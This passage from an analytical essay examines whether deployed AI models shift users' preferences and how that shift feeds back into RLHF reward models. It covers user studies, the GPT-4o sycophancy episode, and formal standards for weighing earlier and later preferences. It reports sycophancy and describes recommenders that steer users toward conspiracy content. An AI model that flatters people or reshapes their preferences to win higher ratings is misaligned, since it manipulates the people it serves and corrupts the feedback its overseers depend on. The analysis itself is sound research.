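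Other measures shifted towards the warm models. People who used them felt sadder when the conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. A reward model trained on engagement ratings would learn to score warmth lower over time, while one trained on whether people return might learn to score it higher. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, the kind developers typically train on, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

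This study comes closest to measuring preference shift, because it randomly assigned repeated exposure and tracked judgments of the model's own behaviour. But each person rated only one version, in a new conversation each time, and never compared fixed pairs of responses. Boredom with a daily task may explain some of the decline. The evidence on the direction of the shift is mixed, and it seems unlikely that a single positive b fits all kinds of judgment.

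### When judgments change for other reasons

People also change their answers without any model influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

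This instability makes people harder to predict. Models trained on the choices of the least stable participants had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher than models of the most stable ones, and the errors for the unstable group increased over time. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning by considering fewer features of the patients. Others seemed to answer partly at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive.

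None of this is evidence of influence by AI, because the participants made their choices without using a model. Random changes also affect a reward model differently from influence. If 75 people in 100 really prefer response A but everyone gives the opposite answer 13 per cent of the time, about 69 in 100 will pick A. The fitted reward gap between the two responses falls from 1.1 to 0.8, whichever response the deployed model favours. With influence, the choices of people who used the model would shift in a particular direction compared with those of similar people who didn't.

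The way developers ask for judgments can also change the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of routes through a simple driving game. Each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. One route may have earned more points so far while the other shows better decisions, so people can reasonably prefer either. The researchers tried displaying calculated scores, training people to apply a particular rule, and rewording the question. Every method shifted answers significantly towards at least one of the tested rules, although the game's rewards stayed the same. Displaying scores and training people had the most consistent effects, but the training did not carry over to a new task.

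A developer who asks people to judge old pairs again must keep the instructions and screen layout the same. Otherwise, the effect of new guidelines introduced along with a new model could be mistaken for a shift in preferences.

A model may also write the judgments itself. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A detector classified 21 per cent of the reviews as AI-generated, although the conference prohibits this. Among papers with one human and one generated review, the generated reviews gave scores about one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. If paid annotators used a language model in the same way, their labels would move towards that model's judgments even if their own judgments stayed the same.

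Abdulhai and colleagues also gave 55 of 100 people access to a chatbot for an essay on whether money leads to happiness. About half of those 55 used it heavily, and their essays were 69 per cent more likely to take no side than essays by people without access. This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because people chose how heavily to use the chatbot, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. An essay also may not match what its writer believes. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), based on five studies with 2,939 writers, likewise concerns how AI help changes other people's perceptions of writers' political opinions.

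### From judgments to training data

A deployed system can strongly affect what people do on a platform without changing their tastes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured performative power in the field with a browser experiment, in which Google's top result lost 42 per cent of its clicks when it moved down one place. A search engine that trained on clicks without correcting for position would treat some of the effect of its own ranking as user preference.

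The experiment also shows that outsiders can measure such effects. The researchers, one of them from Italy's competition authority, rearranged search results in volunteers' browsers without having to change anything at Google. But the experiment measured what people clicked on, not whether their judgment of the pages had changed.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, described earlier, is a clear public case of user feedback affecting a model. OpenAI tested the update's changes separately, including a new reward based on users' ratings, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests looked good, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

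This shows that ordinary users' judgments can enter training and change a widely used model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Response shift is also certain in this kind of data, because users can rate only the responses ChatGPT gives them.

The episode does not show that ChatGPT had changed what its users liked. If they preferred agreeable answers from the start, a reward based on their ratings would produce flattery even with b = 0. OpenAI also did not say how much of the change in ChatGPT's behavior came from the ratings.

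OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may reduce flattery if people tire of it, as Kirk and colleagues found they do with warmth. But it also gives any change in users' tastes more time to affect their ratings.

There is therefore strong evidence that user judgments enter training, but there seems to be no evidence that a model first changed those judgments and that the change then measurably affected a later model.

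### Testing with random assignment

OpenAI already tries new models on a small share of users before release. A developer could extend such a trial by keeping some randomly chosen users on the old model for several months while others get the new one. Both groups would then judge the same fixed pairs of responses. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, detecting a rise from 75 to 80 per cent in the share who prefer a given response takes about 1,100 people per group, each judging one pair. Detecting a rise to 77 per cent takes about 7,100 per group, which a company with millions of users could easily reach.

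The trial would measure only the difference between two models' influence. Measuring a model's total influence requires people who don't use it, and even they may read text that others wrote with it. This spillover would make the groups more alike, so the trial would underestimate the effect. Users who dislike the new model may also leave, which would make the remaining users seem to have grown fonder of it. The developer should therefore measure everyone's judgments at the start and try to follow up with those who leave.

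Testing several strengths of one trait would reveal more than a single comparison. Kirk and colleagues did this with warmth and found that moderately warm versions were the most appealing and that stronger warmth put people off. A trial with only two versions could have missed this.

### Detecting drift in a stream of data

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called CheckerBoard for systems that receive a continuous stream of cases. It replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, such as class 1 for every case with a feature value below zero and class 0 for the rest. After a set number of cases, the pattern flips. If predicting class 1 attracts more similar cases, cases below zero should become more common until the flip, and cases above zero should become more common afterwards. Drift from other causes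 would follow this schedule only by coincidence.

The test was tried mainly on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. Longer periods between flips made model-caused drift easier to detect, because the feedback had more time to build up. When there was no such drift, the test raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs, even though its significance level was 1 per cent. The test also worked less well when the real model handled more of the cases. A bank or hospital could hardly give many people arbitrary predictions to run this test.

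The method tests for changes in which cases arrive, so for a chatbot it would detect changes in what users ask. To test for shifts in preference, a developer could alternate between two response styles on a schedule and track people's choices on fixed pairs of responses. This would work only if tastes responded within each period, and it could miss a change that did not reverse when the style switched.

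### Estimating influence without an experiment

Regulators and outside researchers often cannot randomize what a platform does. Simply comparing users who received different recommendations is misleading, because a platform recommends more videos on a subject to people who already watch them. Comparing only users with the same recorded behaviour does not help if recommendations depend entirely on that record, because those users all receive the same recommendations.

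Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, get around this by following users over time. Let x_t be what a person watches in week t and u_t what the platform recommends. They assume that

x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t,

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1}),

where ξ_t is a random outside influence, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin that makes people watch videos about it. The function g is the effect of recommendations on viewing. Cheng and colleagues proved that the data can identify this effect if viewing has such shocks in two successive weeks and the platform's recommendations respond to them sufficiently. A shock in only one week is generally not enough.

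For example, suppose Ana and Ben each watched five hours of Bitcoin videos last week, but the week before, Ana watched five hours and Ben only one. The platform's recommendations partly carry over from earlier weeks, so it now recommends ten Bitcoin videos to Ana and six to Ben. If Ana then watches 5 hours and Ben 4.2, the four extra recommendations account for 0.8 hours, or 0.2 hours per recommendation. With many users, random differences between people average out.

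The calculation assumes that viewing two weeks ago affects this week's viewing only through last week's viewing and recommendations. If Ana's longer spell of watching also gave her a lasting taste for the subject, the estimate would wrongly include the extra viewing due to that taste in the effect of the latest recommendations. If the taste accounts for 0.4 of the 0.8 hours, the true effect is 0.1 hours per recommendation rather than 0.2. Cheng and colleagues suggest including long-term habits in the recorded state x_t, but a platform may not have a good measure of taste. The method therefore works best for immediate effects on behaviour and is least reliable when tastes change slowly.

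### What developers could publish

A developer could publish what share of its preference data comes from regular users of its models, what share of the compared responses its current model wrote, and how much weight user ratings have in the reward. It could also report how often people change their answers when shown the same pair again, and how answers to a fixed set of pairs differ between users of a new model and users who kept the old one. To estimate b, one would divide that last difference, in log-odds, by the difference between the reward gaps behind the two models. All these figures are averages, so publishing them would not expose anyone's conversations.

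No major developer seems to publish measurements of how much its deployed models change users' judgments. OpenAI's account of the April update lists measures from its user trials, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, but gives no values. Zhu and colleagues reported how much a new version of the mental-health chatbot Ash increased the share of users who returned. This is an effect on behaviour, and it doesn't show whether the same users had come to judge the chatbot's responses differently.

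## Does a stable reward model show what people want?

A developer who has retrained a reward model until it stops changing might reason as follows:

1. The model correctly predicts which responses people now prefer.
2. Retraining it on new comparisons leaves it unchanged.
3. Therefore it has learned what people want.

The model's stability under retraining adds little to the argument, because refitting can't improve a model that already predicts people's choices correctly. A model can also be both accurate and stable when it produced most of the preferences it predicts. In the two-style example with b = 0.9, the stable model correctly predicts that 88 per cent of people will choose A, but only 55 per cent would have chosen it without the model's influence.

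Reaching a stable point is not reassuring in itself, because a developer could reach one whether the model had informed its users or manipulated them. Common training methods lead to stable mixtures of models however people respond. Farina and Perdomo describe a stable point as one where models shape the data so that "their own predictions look optimal in hindsight".

The argument is even weaker if there are several stable points. When people react to the mix of styles they read, the same population can settle with either 77 or 34 per cent choosing A, depending on the first reward model. Suppose two companies serve similar groups of people, and one ends up at 77 per cent and the other at 34. Both reward models satisfy both premises, so the argument would prove both that people like these want A and that they want B.

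The two groups really do want different things by now, so the conclusion applies only to what people want after using a particular model. It doesn't follow that they would have wanted the same things if they hadn't used that model, or that the model serves them well.

### Every preference comes from somewhere

One better reply is that all preferences have causes, so a model's part in forming them can't be enough to discredit them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence that people form many preferences as they choose. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information. After choosing between two options, people often come to like the chosen one more, especially if they had no strong preference before. Some institutions also shape preferences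 on purpose, for example through health campaigns that discourage smoking.

This reply is right about where preferences come from, but the argument still fails. If some influences on preferences are acceptable and others are not, the developer needs to know how a preference arose, but a comparison records only which response somebody picked.

Another reply is that some information about people's original preferences may remain after repeated retraining. It does in the two-style example, where, for b between 0 and 1, the style most people preferred at first is still the majority's choice at the stable point. But in Hardt's general version, the prediction for one item can affect the outcome for another, and then even weak feedback can reverse a majority.

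Suppose 73 per cent of people initially prefer confident answers for coding questions (log-odds of 1), but only 45 per cent prefer them for medical questions (log-odds of −0.2). As people get used to confident coding answers, they come to like confidence elsewhere, which adds half of the reward gap for coding to the log-odds for medical questions. Retraining settles after two rounds, at reward gaps of 1 for coding and 0.3 for medical questions. By then, 57 per cent of people prefer confident medical answers, and the reward model predicts this exactly.

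People may also endorse a change on reflection. Somebody who has learned from a chatbot to value answers that admit doubt may be glad of the change. Keswani and colleagues argue that whether a developer should follow a change depends on what caused it. An AI should follow people's later choices about kidney patients if they reflect better-formed preferences, but it may be better to ignore the change if people have merely stopped considering all the information. The two cases can look identical in the data. Asking people whether they endorse the change would help, but their answers would reflect the preferences they have now.

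Using preferences from before deployment to avoid these problems is also a choice about which preferences to count, and it leaves out changes of mind that people made for good reasons.

### When earlier and later selves disagree

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model for this problem, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary kind a set of cognitive states h, where h covers anything about a person that affects their evaluations, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. An action can now change both the world and the person, with probability

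P(s′, h′ | s, h, a),

and each h has its own reward function, R_h(s, a, s′). A person's earlier self can therefore score things that happen later, and the later self can score things that happened before. If no policy is the best one for every self that the person could become, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

One of their examples is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge energizes her. Energetic Diana values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. The table compares two policies over ten steps.

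| Preferences that count | Always nudge | Never nudge | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −1,000 | 100 | never nudge |
| Current, at each step | 800 | 100 | always nudge |
| Final | 1,000 | 100 | always nudge |
| Both selves must agree | tired Diana objects | acceptable by default | never nudge |

The example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, has the same rewards and transition probabilities as the example of Diana. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only these numbers can give both answers.

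### What is wrong with each standard?

Judging by initial preferences can keep people from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his preferences, and he later loses interest, the system will steer him back. Retraining the reward model regularly may not help, because if the system keeps people as they are, they will keep expressing the same preferences.

This standard can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. He then finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

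Judging each moment by the preferences a person has at that moment rewards a system for changing people into ones who give higher scores. It can even favor influence that the person would reject both before and after the change. In one example, a person values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence turns them into a second self, who values being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. But over ten steps, leaving the person alone scores 50 in total, while influencing them at every step except the last scores 185.

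A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to either self would be the same, because the two selves would make the same choice in every comparison. The extra 20 points matter only if the two selves' numbers are comparable, and pairwise choices can't show that they are.

Judging by final preferences has the same problem and also ignores any objection people had before their preferences changed. It would favour converting Bob even if the system had only one step. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this standard, because people rate a response after it has already influenced them.

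Under their own proposal, ParetoUD, a policy is acceptable only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among acceptable policies, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career.

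But for Bob and Diana, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that the same would be true in many real cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that the standard may be too cautious, but suggest that if no action is clearly good, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one true set of underlying preferences that would make the standards unnecessary. They also doubt that anyone could measure it. A developer would have to correct people's answers for every bias, or question them when they were fully informed, calm and impartial, which nobody ever quite is.

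### Stable and optimal policies for Bob

Performative stability and optimality don't settle which of a person's preferences should count. Suppose Bob's preferences fully adapt to whichever policy the recommender uses. If it always shows him conspiracy videos, he comes to want them, and if it never shows them, he doesn't. Each policy is best for the preferences it produces, so both are stable.

The performatively optimal policy is to show the videos, because the converted Bob gives a reward of 100 per step and the original Bob only 10. The same calculation makes nudging optimal for Diana. That seems much more reasonable, but for reasons that are not in the calculation.

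Both definitions score a policy with the rewards that exist after people have reacted to it. In effect, they use people's final preferences, with no justification for choosing these over earlier ones. For a reward model, the optimum is even less relevant to what people want, because the model's loss measures only how predictable their choices are.

### Making influence part of the objective

Two proposals from 2026 treat a system's influence on preferences as something to control directly. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their system tries to raise its estimate of a person's well-being, but it may use only policies that meet five conditions:

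- The layers of a person's preferences should not come into too much conflict.
- The person should endorse the result at the end.
- The system should change preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
- It should not make factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The limit on influence compares a policy π with a baseline policy π₀. If d is a distance between preferences and B is the total amount of influence allowed, the condition is

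Σ_t d(E[h_t under π], E[h_t under π₀]) ≤ B.

Some of these conditions have the same faults as the simpler standards. If endorsement is required at the end, the final self gives it, so a converted Bob would approve. A strict limit on influence would protect him but would also stop Diana's trainer. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting, so that an educational system might have the same influence as a human tutor. Much of the ethical question then depends on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

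The formula can also miss large changes in people's preferences because it compares averages. A system that randomly pushed some people strongly towards A and others equally strongly towards B could use none of its allowance. The paper is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure the layers and where to set the limits.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population whose circumstances keep changing. Each user has an AI assistant that learns the user's values from past behaviour and pulls the user towards that record. Users also learn from their circumstances, which favour certain values. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, a single user's values end up behind the favoured ones by

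v(a + m)/(m·w),

where a is the strength of the assistant's pull, m is how quickly it updates its record, and w is how quickly the user learns from circumstances.

With typical settings from their simulations (v = 0.002, m = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 0.04 without any pull, 0.08 with a = 0.1 and 0.24 with a = 0.5. But the gap between the user's values and the assistant's record of them stays at v/m = 0.02 however strong the pull is, so the assistant seems to understand the user equally well in every case. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because users judge the assistant by how well it matches them and keep using it while both fall behind.

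They also simulated a sudden change in circumstances. Users with a weak pull (a = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (a = 0.5) stayed poorly adapted for all 150 steps. "Locked in" may be too strong, though. For a single user with the settings above, the equations imply that the remaining distance halves about every 30 steps with the weak pull and about every 90 with the strong one, so users with a strong pull would also recover eventually.

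To remedy this, Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's pull whenever a user's values are far from those that circumstances favour. The assistant would have to know which values those are. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that these are the right values to have, which they admit is a serious limitation. If society were abandoning protections for human rights, for instance, an assistant that held people to their older values might do good. Their finding that any pull makes users worse off also follows largely from the set-up, because the assistant knows only the user's past and has nothing new to teach them.

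They connect their result to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's argument that people should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves together. An assistant that learns only from the past gives the future selves no weight. But the assistant's actions partly determine which future selves to expect.

### What each standard does to retraining

Performative prediction can show the results of applying each standard, but not which standard to choose. The table uses the earlier two-style example, with s = 0.2 and b = 0.9. The limit of 0.5 on the shift in log-odds is only an illustration.

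| Preferences that count | Reward gap after retraining | Model's prediction for A | Users choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of people the model has not influenced | 0.20 | 55% | 59% |
| Uninfluenced people's and users', equally | 0.36 | 59% | 63% |
| Users', with a shift of at most 0.5 | 0.56 | 64% | 67% |
| Users' current preferences | 2.00 | 88% | 88% |

If we require people's preferences with and without the model's influence to agree on a ranking, we get one here, because most people choose A either way, but this doesn't determine the size of the gap. In the example of medical answers, we get no ranking, because the majority prefers a different answer under the model's influence than without it.

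Only the last row is stable when the developer retrains on users' comparisons without a limit. Ordinary retraining therefore favours users' current preferences, including the part the model created, even if nobody has decided that those preferences should count. To get any other row, a developer has to collect comparisons from people the model hasn't influenced, or measure the shift and stop at a limit.
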